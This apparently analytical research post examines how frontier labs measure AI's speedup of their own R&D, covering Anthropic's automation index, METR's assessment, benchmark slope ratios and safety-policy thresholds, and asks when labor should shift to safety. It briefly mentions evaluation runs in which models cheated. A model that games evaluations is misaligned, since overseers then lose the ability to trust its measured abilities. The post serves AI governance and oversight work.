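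The same thing may be happening in code that AI developers write elsewhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers pull requests from 224 organizations, most of them prominent AI developers. Human comments per thousand lines fell whether or not a pull request showed signs of AI use. By the end of the period, only 17% of pull requests showed such signs, while Anthropic credits more than 80% of merged code to Claude. The two figures measure different things, but AI use often leaves no trace in a pull request, so outsiders tracking automation through repositories like these would probably underestimate it.

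The gap between activity and results looks even larger when researchers can count finished products. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's September 2026 article *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* If both figures applied to the same developers, 2.8x the activity would have produced 1.3x the releases. In Kwa's formula, that gives b of about 0.25, so 8x the code would mean a labor speedup of about 1.7x. This comparison is very rough, since 180% is the top of a range and releases vary widely in how much they contain. But it is one of the few figures that link code to a finished result, and it points to the low end of the table.

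Working code probably gets a research team less of the way to a result than it gets a product team. A product team can ship a feature once its code works, while a research team with working experiment code still has to wait for chips, interpret the outcome, and often conclude that the idea failed. Anthropic reports that its staff now have far more ideas and tools than it has the capacity to pursue. In that situation, more code will add little unless the lab also gets better at choosing what to run.

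AI may also increase code output more in research than in ordinary software work. At the company He and colleagues studied, adopting AI raised pull requests by 44% in repositories created since 2022, but by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. This fits the conjecture of Michels and colleagues that AI helps most with new code, which makes up most of the code in short-lived experiments. So a lab's code count might rise faster than a software company's while its findings rose more slowly. The closest equivalent of a software release would be a finding good enough to go into the next model, but no lab seems to publish a count of those.

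### Who led the work

Counting code also becomes less informative once agents carry out whole tasks, because the time people spend depends less on the amount of code. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed tracking how much of the company's research AI performs. The resulting R&D Automation Index is the source of the figure that Claude "leads" 26% of the work.

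The Chinese technology site IT之家 describes the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic took about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July 2026 work records, including Slack messages, and grouped them into 542 types at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff did each type of task and how much AI contributed. A separate Claude model rated each type from level 0 (no AI involvement) to level 5 (AI working entirely alone). Claude "leads" at level 4. Mint explains that at level 3, Claude does large parts of the task under close human direction.

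More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above in August, so about two-thirds was at level 3. The share at level 4 had been below 1% in February. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges there is no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI's work carries risks. Claude might overrate its own part in a task, or a newer judge might grade more generously than the old one, and the index would rise even if the work hadn't changed. Having people grade a random sample each time would catch much of this error.

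Even a perfectly graded index wouldn't measure speedup, because it doesn't include how long anything takes. Suppose the August shares are shares of working time, with 10% of the work getting no real help, 64% at level 3 and 26% at level 4. If AI makes level 3 work 1.2x faster and level 4 work 2x faster, the work overall becomes about 1.3x faster. If AI makes level 3 work 3x faster and level 4 work 10x faster, the work overall becomes about 2.9x faster. The index would be identical in both cases. AI can even take a large part in work that it slows down, as it did for the developers in METR's first trial.

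The jump from under 1% to 26% in six months could reflect only a modest improvement, because the scale has steps. Letting people check on an agent a little less often could move many tasks from level 3 to level 4 at once. The tasks are also a sample of what staff were doing in July 2026, which includes work they took on only because Claude could do it, so the index has the same weakness as a speedup measured on current tasks.

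The index could still be useful for a trigger. Davidson's second warning sign is whether models can do enough research tasks by themselves that a large speedup may be close, and the index is better suited to testing that than to measuring the speedup. A lab could commit to running a careful trial whenever the share at level 4 passed a set value.

In Anthropic's agent logs, Claude succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended coding tasks by May 2026, up from about 26% half a year earlier. A Claude model was again the judge, and it counted a session as a success only if Claude clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. The increase is good evidence that people can delegate more, but the logs don't show how long the user would have taken alone, or whether they would have attempted the task at all.

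OpenAI's measurements from the same month also concern what its systems can do. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI said that by its own measurements it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported that month, in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, that more than half of the agents' successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range still needed a person to intervene. The time saved on such a task depends on how long the person spent following it and stepping in. If a person spent five hours supervising a successful eight-hour task, the speedup on that task would be only 1.6x.

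METR has since published a detailed outside assessment of one lab, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), after 11 weeks of access to the company's internal data and staff. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), staff told METR that research there advances mainly with AI's help rather than through fully autonomous contributions, which agrees with the index. METR's estimate that progress has roughly doubled draws on benchmark scores, including those of unreleased models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't tell how far work records supported the conclusion. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but added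 that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI is speeding up research.

METR's estimate allows a rough check on the code figure. METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty, so AI alone would be making progress about 1.8x as fast. By Greenblatt's formula, that would require a labor speedup of about 4.2x, and by Kwa's, it would correspond to about 18x as much code as before 2025. Anthropic's 8x is from the spring, and Kwa thought the figure might already have passed 10x by the end of June, so 18x by October isn't absurd. If Anthropic's October count were far below 18x, METR's estimate or at least one of the two formulas would have to be wrong.

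## The pace of AI progress and the thresholds companies tie to it

A developer can also estimate the speedup from its models' progress instead of its staff's work. If AI makes research faster, new models should improve on old ones by more than the earlier trend predicts, or arrive sooner. Developers test every model anyway, so this takes little extra work, and nobody has to guess how long recent work would have taken without AI. But models also improve faster when a company buys more chips, hires more people or has a good idea, so someone has to work out how much of any change came from AI.

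### Putting progress on a scale

Davidson's 2x and 3x levels are based on the computing power needed to train a model of a fixed ability. The lab has to choose that ability and stick with it, but within a couple of years its best models will be far beyond it. A method that only helps in the largest models would barely show up in the measurement.

Most people who track progress therefore use benchmark scores. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one number per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It uses item response theory, a technique from educational testing that estimates how able the students are and how hard the questions are at the same time:

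expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Epoch fits these numbers for all models and benchmarks together, so it can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark.

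Anthropic introduced its own version of the index with Mythos Preview in April 2026. Most of the benchmarks are internal, so the scores don't match Epoch's. Anthropic fits one straight line to its best models' scores up to some date and another to the scores after that date, then divides the second slope by the first. A slope ratio of 2 would mean capability is growing twice as fast as before.

The ratio is fairly fragile. Only models that beat all of Anthropic's earlier ones count, so it rests on a handful of data points, and few benchmarks are hard enough to test the newest models well. On easy benchmarks, a few badly written questions can shift the result a lot, because the formula implies that going from 98% to 99% is about 18 times as large a gain in capability as going from 50% to 51%. Anthropic also says that a different but reasonable choice of benchmarks could have made Mythos Preview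 look stronger or weaker.

Whether progress is "twice as fast" also depends on the scale. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic says that time horizons used to double every seven months and now double about every four. That is about 1.75x as fast when counted in doublings, but the number of hours gained each month was already growing under the old trend. Epoch's index has risen in a nearly straight line for long stretches, so a steeper line is a natural definition of acceleration, but a company that promises to act at 2x has to specify which rate of progress must double.

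### Deciding whether AI is the cause

According to Epoch AI, the best score on its index grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. AI can't have caused much of this speedup, because the coding tools of the time mostly suggested a few lines of code as people typed. The speedup came around the time labs began to train reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. A trigger based only on the pace of progress might have gone off because of a new training method.

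Growth in computing power is easier to account for. If a lab's computing power has tripled every year, that growth is already part of the old trend, and it can explain a steeper trend only if it has sped up. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR checked this at Anthropic and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration it found. The same reasoning applies to staff and to the computing power used for experiments, which might explain some of the acceleration that METR doesn't credit to AI.

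New methods are the hardest cause of progress to separate from AI's contribution, because a researcher may have an idea and agents may then run the forty experiments that show it works. Anthropic dealt with this by asking the people involved whether AI had helped significantly with the advances behind Mythos Preview. Such interviews are good at establishing who had the idea, but probably worse at establishing how much longer the method would have taken if people had run all the experiments, which is what matters for a speedup. Crediting each advance to the person who thought of it therefore tends to understate AI's share.

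### What the thresholds say and set off

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a policy with levels for AI that automates or speeds up AI research.

| Company and level | Test | What crossing it sets off |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, automated R&D | AI progress doubles, plausibly in large part because of automation, or models could replace all research staff at no more than five times the cost | Outside review of heavily redacted risk reports; delay in some circumstances |
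| OpenAI, High | A model helps as much as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Security controls |
| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman AI research scientist, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | A halt to development until safeguards are ready |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI has sped up AI progress substantially over historical rates | Mainly stronger security for the model's weights |
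| Google DeepMind, automation | A model could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | Mainly stronger security for the model's weights |

None of these thresholds requires the company that set it to move labor or computing power to safety research. Some of the safeguards would take a lot of work, but no company says how many people or chips it would assign to them.

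Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July 8, requires progress for its threshold to be twice as fast as Anthropic would otherwise expect, and twice the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, so that progress would probably accelerate further if the trend continued. The standard for pace is high, but the standard for attributing the speedup to AI is quite low, since "plausible" is weaker than "likely".

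Anthropic illustrates its 2x threshold with an example. If in a normal year it uses 3x as much compute and its algorithms become 3x as efficient, the combined gain is 9x. Doubling the rate of progress would mean a gain of 81x, or two normal years of progress in one. If compute still only tripled, algorithms would have to become 27x as efficient, which is three normal years of software progress. In this example, Anthropic's 2x is therefore the same as Davidson's danger level of 3x. By Greenblatt's formula, reaching that level would take a labor speedup of about 7.4x, compared with 5.3x on his own assumptions about the role of algorithms.

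Anthropic revised this test twice in 2026. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that the test refers to AI capabilities overall, since readers could have taken the February version to mean doubling researchers' productivity. In July, it decided that the threshold isn't crossed when progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would be far slower without AI, because the trend might simply stay steady. That makes sense for a test meant to catch runaway progress. But it is the wrong test for deciding when to reassign AI labor, because AI could be doing most of the research at Anthropic, and be very useful for safety work, without ever crossing the threshold.

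Crossing it also has modest consequences. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, Anthropic used to promise that it would stop training at a certain threshold unless it could be certain that the AI would be safe. It dropped that promise in February 2026, and one executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic now commits to delay in two situations:

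- It has, or will soon have, a model past the threshold, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic would then delay until it could make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer had a significant lead.
- There is strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument. Anthropic would then delay until its own protections were at least as good as theirs.

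In a close race with a careless rival, neither applies. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but doesn't promise to.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organization GovAI, adds that Anthropic commits to pursue the relevant goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap once it reaches this threshold. These include ambitious security projects, logs of all critical AI development that AI can search for threats, and systematic tests of Claude's behavior. Anthropic calls them public goals on which it will grade itself, not hard commitments. It is already working on them, so it isn't clear how much crossing the threshold would change.

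The February rewrite also removed a lower threshold, AI that can fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had said in its policy's change log that it was increasingly difficult to confidently rule out this capability. In version 3.4, Anthropic says it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds that trigger milder versions of the safeguards. A 2x or 3x labor speedup that moved some AI labor to safety would be one such threshold.

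OpenAI sets out its tests in its April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, which it described in May 2026 as still the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). A fivefold pace is a much later trigger than Anthropic's twofold one. By Greenblatt's formula, it corresponds to a labor speedup of about 34x, slightly beyond the range in which he trusts the formula. OpenAI also waits until that pace has lasted several months, by which time it would have made more than a year's worth of progress at the 2024 rate. The alternative test, a superhuman research scientist, could be met sooner, but the critique *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* points out that OpenAI gives no criterion for telling one from today's narrowly superhuman systems. It also objects that OpenAI never defines which safeguards would be good enough at the Critical level.

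OpenAI has come close to a Critical level in cybersecurity, and its response gives some idea of what it would do in AI research. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that its upcoming Astra model might meet that threshold. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and worked on monitoring, alignment and containment. The threshold therefore affected what people worked on, at least for a time, although OpenAI's framework didn't specify how much labor should go to that work.

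Google DeepMind's tests in the table come from the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. An earlier version gave 2x the 2020–24 rate of progress as an example of substantial acceleration. The September version gives no number, which leaves the company more room to decide that the level hasn't been reached.

### Anthropic's own readings, April to November 2026

Mythos Preview was the first model Anthropic tested with its slope ratio. The ratio was between 1.86x and 4.3x, depending on which earlier model marked the start of the new trend. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an essay on the same model, describes about half a year's normal progress in two months. One strong model is enough to produce a high ratio over such a short window, and Anthropic said it didn't know whether the trend would continue.

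Anthropic concluded that the bend was real but that AI hadn't doubled the pace. Part of its case was the limit that computing power places on research, and the early claims about the model that shrank on inspection. It gave two other reasons:

- People had made the advances it could identify, without significant help from the AI models of the time.
- The faster trend reflected work done with earlier models, so even if AI had caused it, the model responsible wouldn't be Mythos Preview.

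Anthropic says the first reason is its most direct evidence and also the one it can least support in public, because the details would help competitors. It shared more with outside reviewers. Its decision rested mainly on a separate judgment by the person responsible for the policy, who thought the model wasn't close to replacing researchers, especially senior ones. Anthropic was less confident in that conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

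In a footnote to the Redwood Research post, Greenblatt objects that the second reason seems backward, because if weaker AIs had already sped up research a lot, one should expect a stronger one to speed it up even more. He calls this a minor or moderate issue, but the second reason doesn't seem to help Anthropic. It is unnecessary if the first reason is right and earlier models contributed little, and it is grounds for alarm about Mythos Preview if the first reason is wrong. Anthropic is right that the bend couldn't directly measure what Mythos Preview would do, but this leaves the model's effect uncertain and is no reason for reassurance.

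Later estimates moved closer to the threshold. In July, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5, which is less capable overall than its Fable 5 model, didn't cross it. In September, the company still reported no sustained doubling for Opus 5.5, but according to thezvi, the estimated speedup was at least 1.5x in that model's system card and about 1.7x in a card for one of the small Haiku models. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on the company's index had grown 1.9x as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval from 1.5x to 2.8x. According to the Indian Express, METR also found that AI's contribution to the acceleration was growing over time.

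METR's finding is compatible with Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview, since AI could have contributed little to that model's development and a lot to its successors'. The finding also fits Greenblatt's expectation that stronger models would speed up research more. But neither he nor METR's team expected such a large effect. According to thezvi, Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15x to 1.3x this year.

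Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold is disputed. In early November, it told prospective investors in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the American public, that it "may imminently meet" the test. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concludes from METR's report that Anthropic has already met it. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation. The central estimate of 1.9x is just short of 2x, but METR's baseline period includes months in which AI was already helping, while Anthropic's test calls for a baseline without significant AI contributions. Such a baseline would probably be slower, which would raise the ratio. The case for Cotra's reading therefore seems fairly strong, though Anthropic's test leaves room to argue about whether the acceleration will continue.

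METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models Anthropic had on July 15 were already past the company's early warning threshold, although it agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. In his statement in ETV Bharat, McCandlish said that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stands relative to its policy.

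### Why the public trend looked flat

Outsiders who relied on public data saw little of the speedup that Anthropic's staff reported. Epoch AI measured growth of about 14 points a year on its index from September 2024 to the start of September 2026. The figure was about 15 in an earlier edition with data to December 2025. Ramez Naam (2026), in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. Over the same period, the speedup reported by Anthropic's staff rose from 1.5x to 4x and then, for users of its best internal model, to about 12x, according to The Indian Express. If the staff were right, Greenblatt's formula implies that overall progress should be about 2.9x as fast.

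The gap exists partly because Epoch can only score models that outsiders can use. METR's figure includes three internal Anthropic models that finished training between July and October 2026. thezvi notes that with public models alone, one can argue that Mythos Preview was a single jump and that the rate otherwise stayed the same. Epoch's trend also follows the best model from any company, so Anthropic could speed up for a while by catching up with its rivals without making the best overall score rise any faster. That would make METR's 1.9x somewhat less alarming, since progress by catching up doesn't last.

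Delay also explains some of it. A model released in September uses methods that researchers worked out months earlier, with help from weaker AIs. It makes more sense to compare September's models with the 4x that staff reported in March, which by the same formula would make progress 1.75x as fast. Progress on the index should then speed up over the next few months, as models built with 12x help come out. If it doesn't, the 12x figure is probably very wrong.

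The staff's 12x estimate may be too high. Dividing it by the two rough corrections from the earlier section on surveys, for people's overestimates and for extra tasks of little value, gives a labor speedup of about 3.8x to 5.4x. Working backwards through Greenblatt's formula from METR's 1.9x gives about 4.7x. The agreement could be luck, especially since the 1.9x is an average over a year and the 12x describes only the latest model. But there is no need to assume that the staff are mostly right and the index is missing most of the speedup.

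An index can still miss abilities that matter for research. *When AI builds itself* describes choosing which problems to work on and which results to trust as the area where people still do better than Claude, and benchmarks mostly test well-defined tasks with checkable answers. The index overstates how much closer models are to doing research alone if their judgment is improving more slowly than the skills it measures, and could understate it if their judgment is improving quickly. Because the error could go either way, pointing to it is a weak reply to someone who thinks progress hasn't accelerated.

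Even a confirmed doubling would not show whether progress will keep accelerating. The staff reports that Cunningham and colleagues used implied about 9% more research effort per point on Epoch's index, below the 15% or more needed for a self-sustaining loop. The newer reports don't clearly change this. The speedup staff reported doubled over a few months, from about 6x with Mythos 5 to about 12x. If Anthropic was gaining points at twice Epoch's usual rate, it would have gained roughly 7 to 15 points in three to six months, and each point would have raised the reported speedup by about 5% to 10%. This calculation is very rough because Anthropic's scale differs from Epoch's.

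Progress can still double without that loop if the company keeps adding chips and staff while AI makes the staff faster. Cotra points out that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, within a year. METR found no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would stop this acceleration. Based on Cunningham and colleagues' numbers, it wouldn't compound yet without more chips and staff. But a year of data from one company isn't enough to tell whether progress has moved to a faster steady pace or has begun to accelerate continuously, and Anthropic's test requires the company to judge which is happening.

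## Whether the signal comes early enough

On November 5, 2026, METR published its finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. The faster trend had begun around October 2025, so outsiders learned its size about 13 months after it started. A trigger with the same delay could easily come after the company should have acted.

Several things have to happen before AI labor shifts to safety. AI has to make people's work faster, and that work has to reach a finished model before progress changes. Then someone has to collect enough data to tell the change from luck, work out whether AI caused it, decide to act, and move the labor. Models keep improving throughout.

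### How long measurements have taken

| METR's measurement | Period it covers | Published | Growth in time horizons from start to publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| First developer trial | February to June 2025 | July 2025 | 2.4x |
| Second developer trial | from August 2025 | late February 2026, as unreliable | about 3x |
| Assessment of Anthropic | from October 2025 | November 2026 | about 9.5x |

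The last column assumes that time horizons double every four months, which several estimates from 2026 support, including Anthropic's. METR (2026) found a doubling time of 196 days over its whole series of models, which would make the column's values 1.7x, 2x and 4x. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant in the first trial thought it would be a mistake to still cite the trial's result three months later.

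Testing a model is much quicker than running a trial. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the whole process takes at least one to two weeks. METR connects the model to tools, adjusts the setup on a few practice tasks, and then makes about 1,000 runs, six for each task. The runs should take a day, but the software often breaks, and several people have to check for runs in which the model cheated. METR doesn't promise to test every model, and when it updated the page in May 2026 it had published no time horizon for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5. A lab that tested its own models wouldn't have this gap.

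At Anthropic, finding the cause of the acceleration took longer than noticing it. Anthropic noticed the steeper trend in April 2026, about six months after it began, but attributed it to people. According to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the company's August risk report still said that its models hadn't reached its threshold. METR didn't attribute most of the acceleration to AI until November. It based this partly on how long the acceleration had lasted, because a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough could have started it but couldn't explain why it continued. Evidence of this kind takes time to build up, however quickly anyone analyzes it.

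The 13 months probably overstate how late the signal was. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR thinks other factors played a larger role in late 2025, so Anthropic may have been right in April. But a year of data and 11 weeks of access still left a lot of uncertainty. METR's estimate ranges from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and is 1.4x when other labs' models are included. A company that wanted to be sure it had passed 2x could reasonably have waited longer.

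The final step, moving the labor, could be the shortest, because an agent can start a new task as soon as it is assigned. The lab needs to have tasks and a way to check the results ready, but it can prepare these long before the trigger goes off. No lab seems to have published how long such a move would take.

### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that AI starts to speed up a lab's software progress at month 0 and the speedup doubles every six months from 1x. After t months the speedup is 2^(t/6), which reaches Davidson's danger level of 3x at month 9.5.

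Davidson's two rules look for three years' worth of progress in 18 months, or one year's worth in six. To see when each goes off, count progress in months at the old pace. In a window of W months that ends at month T, the lab makes

progress = (W − T) + (6 / ln 2) × (2^(T/6) − 1), if T is at most W

The first term is the part of the window before AI helped, when progress ran at 1x. The second adds up the speedup from month 0 to month T. If the whole window falls after month 0, the formula becomes

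progress = (6 / ln 2) × (2^(T/6) − 2^((T − W)/6))

The 18-month rule requires 36 months' worth of progress within its window. The lab reaches that at month 13.2, when the window contains 4.8 months of progress at the old pace and about 31.2 months' worth of faster progress. By then the current speedup is 4.6x, and the lab passed 3x nearly four months earlier. The six-month rule requires 12 months' worth of progress, which the lab reaches at month 8.8, when the speedup is 2.8x.

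The rules do better if the speedup grows more slowly, as the table shows.

| Speedup doubles every | Reaches 3x | 18-month rule goes off | Six-month rule goes off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | month 4.8 | month 8.5, at 7.1x | month 5.7, at 3.7x |
| 6 months | month 9.5 | month 13.2, at 4.6x | month 8.8, at 2.8x |
| 12 months | month 19.0 | month 20.2, at 3.2x | month 14.9, at 2.4x |
| 24 months | month 38.0 | month 32.6, at 2.6x | month 27.0, at 2.2x |

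Davidson meant the 18-month rule to warn of a 2x speedup before the lab reached 3x. This works only if the speedup takes more than about 14 months to double. An average over 18 months includes slower early progress, so it falls further below the current speedup when the speedup grows faster.

METR's 1.9x for Anthropic is also an average over about a year. If the speedup grew steadily from 1x over that year, it doubled about every seven months and had reached roughly 3.2x by October 2026. The 18-month rule would then trigger around the end of 2026. If the speedup instead jumped to 1.9x and stayed there, the rule would never trigger, because 18 months would bring only 34 months of progress. The comparison is rough because Davidson's rules cover only software, but it suggests that a six-month doubling time isn't an absurd assumption.

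These dates also assume that someone is measuring constantly and acts at once. Forethought's note suggests measuring every two months, which adds an average delay of one month. A review as long as METR's would add two and a half months. If deciding and moving the labor takes another month, the labor would move at about month 17.7 under the 18-month rule, when the speedup is 7.7x. By then, the lab would have made more than three years' worth of progress at the old pace since passing 3x. Under the six-month rule, the labor would move at month 13.3, when the speedup is 4.7x and the lab has made about 14 months' worth of progress at the old pace since passing 3x.

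Davidson's design avoids most of the harm of waiting for the review, because the lab pauses while it investigates. Under a rule that only moves labor once the review is finished, research continues in the meantime.

### Setting the level lower

To move the labor by the time the speedup reaches 3x, with the same four and a half months for checking, review and decision, the lab needs the signal at month 5. The current speedup would then be 1.8x. But the lab would have made 19.8 months of progress over the previous 18 months, only 10% more than usual, and 7.8 months of progress over the previous six, 30% more than usual. METR couldn't measure Anthropic's speedup to within 30% even with a year of data, so nobody could rely on a rule set this low.

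A shorter window also makes false alarms more likely. Suppose progress is still normal, and measurements of it are typically off by three months of progress in either direction, whatever the length of the window. A false alarm under the 18-month rule would take an error of 18 months, six times the typical size. Under the six-month rule it would take an error of six months, which would happen in about 2% of checks. With six checks a year, the chance of a false alarm in any year would be about 13% if the checks were independent, and somewhat lower because the windows overlap.

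A breakthrough such as a new training method worth six months of ordinary progress would trigger the six-month rule by itself but leave the 18-month rule far from its threshold. Davidson's condition that AI must very likely be the cause would screen out most of these cases. But establishing the cause was the slowest part at Anthropic, so that step might use up the roughly four months that the shorter window saves.

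If the speedup grows quickly, a trigger based only on the pace of progress will be either late or unreliable. The lab also needs a signal that changes earlier.

### Signs that come before faster progress

The labor speedup is one such sign because it grows faster than progress does. By Greenblatt's formula, a labor speedup of 3x corresponds to about 1.8x research progress, which the lab in the example reaches at month 5.2. That is more than four months before progress reaches 3x, about as long as the check, the review and the decision take. The lead is even longer in practice, since a better method takes time to reach a finished model. But the lead is only useful if the lab can measure the labor speedup, and surveys and trials have mismeasured it in opposite directions.

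A lab can also test a new model before anyone uses it for real work, to see whether it can do research tasks alone. Davidson proposes such a test for cases where the speedup jumps. If a new model took a lab from 1x to 4x overnight, the 18-month rule would take six months to trigger and the six-month rule would take two. A test before deployment would avoid that delay.

These tests have been poor measures of the current speedup, and anyone who took them as proof of a large one would have been wrong. Claude Opus 4.6 had passed most of Anthropic's research tests by February 2026, but METR (2026) reported little speedup from its second trial that month. That trial probably understated the speedup, but the staff Anthropic surveyed also didn't think the model could replace an entry-level researcher.

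Research tests did better as an early warning. A company that started preparing when its tests stopped being informative would have had time to finish, because METR reported a doubling about nine months later. One success doesn't prove much, since models had been passing research tests for some time without any measured acceleration.

The difficulty of the test matters a lot. When METR found a doubling, it also said that AI couldn't yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the core stages of model training, according to Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența artificială începe să-și accelereze propria dezvoltare*. A test that required such contributions wouldn't have given a signal by October 2026, even though progress was probably about 1.8x as fast with AI as without it. METR's result is a reason to make Davidson's test easy, because people working closely with AI can apparently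 get a long way towards a 3x speedup before AI does much alone.

Davidson suggests starting with basic research tasks and building harder tests as models come close to passing. If a model passes and the lab decides to continue, he wants the lab to reconsider that decision every month for six months and to choose a new test or trial that would make it pause.

In 2025, a long time horizon did not come with a large measured speedup. METR estimated in August that GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, longer than the tasks in METR's first trial, which developers had kept to two hours or less. Yet the trial that began that month measured almost no speedup for newly recruited developers. METR gives reasons why time horizons and speedup can differ. METR's two-hour tasks are those that a new hire with little context would finish in two hours, and a developer who knows the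 project would often be faster. Agents also do substantially worse when METR judges the whole result than when it only runs automatic checks.

Time horizons then stopped being reliable when they might have been most useful. Since May 2026, METR has warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Anthropic's acceleration was under way by then. A lab that had set its trigger at, say, a 40-hour horizon couldn't have known when it reached that point.

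### What CSET and GovAI would track

The January 2026 workshop report by Toner and colleagues, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), separates indicators partly by whether they lead or trail. Measures of general ability and benchmarks of research tasks may lead, because models can do a task before companies use them for it. Information from inside companies, such as what staff delegate to AI and how fast methods improve, may trail, but it describes real use.

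Toner and colleagues arrange the benchmarks as a ladder, with engineering at the bottom, followed by running experiments, coming up with ideas, and setting strategy. They knew of no benchmarks for ideas or strategy, and warn that evidence about the upper rungs may not appear until shortly before AI can do all of AI research. As a partial substitute, they suggest watching how long AI takes to climb from one rung to the next. If it took a year to get from engineering to experiments and six months from there to ideas, strategy might be close. But with only four rungs, there would be very few intervals to estimate from.

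They also found that more data may not settle arguments about automation. Someone who expects slow progress can say that AI has automated only the easy tasks, and someone who expects fast progress can blame any obstacle on poor tools. A lab that waits for its staff to agree on what an indicator means could therefore wait until it is too late, which is a good reason to set the trigger level in advance.

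Chan and colleagues, most of them at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), propose 14 metrics, some of which a lab could read with almost no delay. One is how the lab divides its computing power, since automation could shift more of it towards running AI agents internally. Another is computing costs as a share of research spending. A third is the list of actions AI systems may take without human approval. That list should change before the work does, because someone has to grant a permission before an agent can use it.

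None of these has a published record to compare with measured speedups, so it is hard to say how well they would have predicted them. Like Anthropic's automation index, they measure how much AI does, not how much faster research goes. Chan and colleagues say that benchmarks can show that automation is getting closer without showing how far away it is, and they recommend reading several metrics together.

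### Forecasts as a trigger

A lab could also use a forecast and move labor once it expects to reach a 3x speedup within the time it needs to act. In the example, a lab that knew at month 5 that its speedup was 1.8x and doubling every six months would expect to reach 3x in about four and a half months.

Whether this works depends on the forecasters, who have made large errors about AI. They have tended to underestimate how quickly models improve:

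- *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a researcher at METR, describes software forecasts that already seemed much too conservative a month later.
- Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report that language models mostly drafted under human review, describe an experiment from 2021–23. Both AI experts and people with strong forecasting records underestimated progress on benchmarks such as MATH, a set of mathematics problems.
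- After reading METR's assessment of Anthropic, Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, wrote that AI was much better at AI research than he had realized, and was improving faster.

The best-known error in predicting how much AI helps people at work went the other way. Economists and machine learning experts expected AI to save developers a lot of time in METR's first trial, but it slowed them down. A forecast of the labor speedup depends on both how good models will be and how much they will help, so the two errors might partly cancel, though we can't count on that.

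A forecast trigger also lets a lab easily avoid acting by forecasting slower progress. The lab would need to say in advance who makes the forecast and how, and preferably publish earlier forecasts so that others can compare them with what happened.

### The costs of acting too early and too late

Acting late matters because a lab can't undo the progress it has made. In the worked example, the lab makes about 14 months' worth of progress between passing a 3x speedup and when the 18-month rule is triggered, before any review. During that time, most AI labor is still working on capabilities.

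A late signal would do much less harm if the speedup stopped growing soon afterwards, as it would if a shortage of computing power slowed research. Davidson says that the roughly 2x acceleration at Anthropic rules out the strongest claims that such a shortage will hold research back, but he still finds it plausible that one will matter later.

If a lab moved half of its capabilities labor and associated computing power to safety, its research would progress half as fast by Greenblatt's formula. Doing this four months too early would set the lab back about two months. The lab can move the labor back, and it keeps the safety research. But a company in Greenblatt and Larsen's Plan C might lead its rivals by only a month, so a two-month delay could erase its lead. Acting early also means that weaker AIs do the safety research, which seems to be Greenblatt and Larsen's reason for slowing down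 late.

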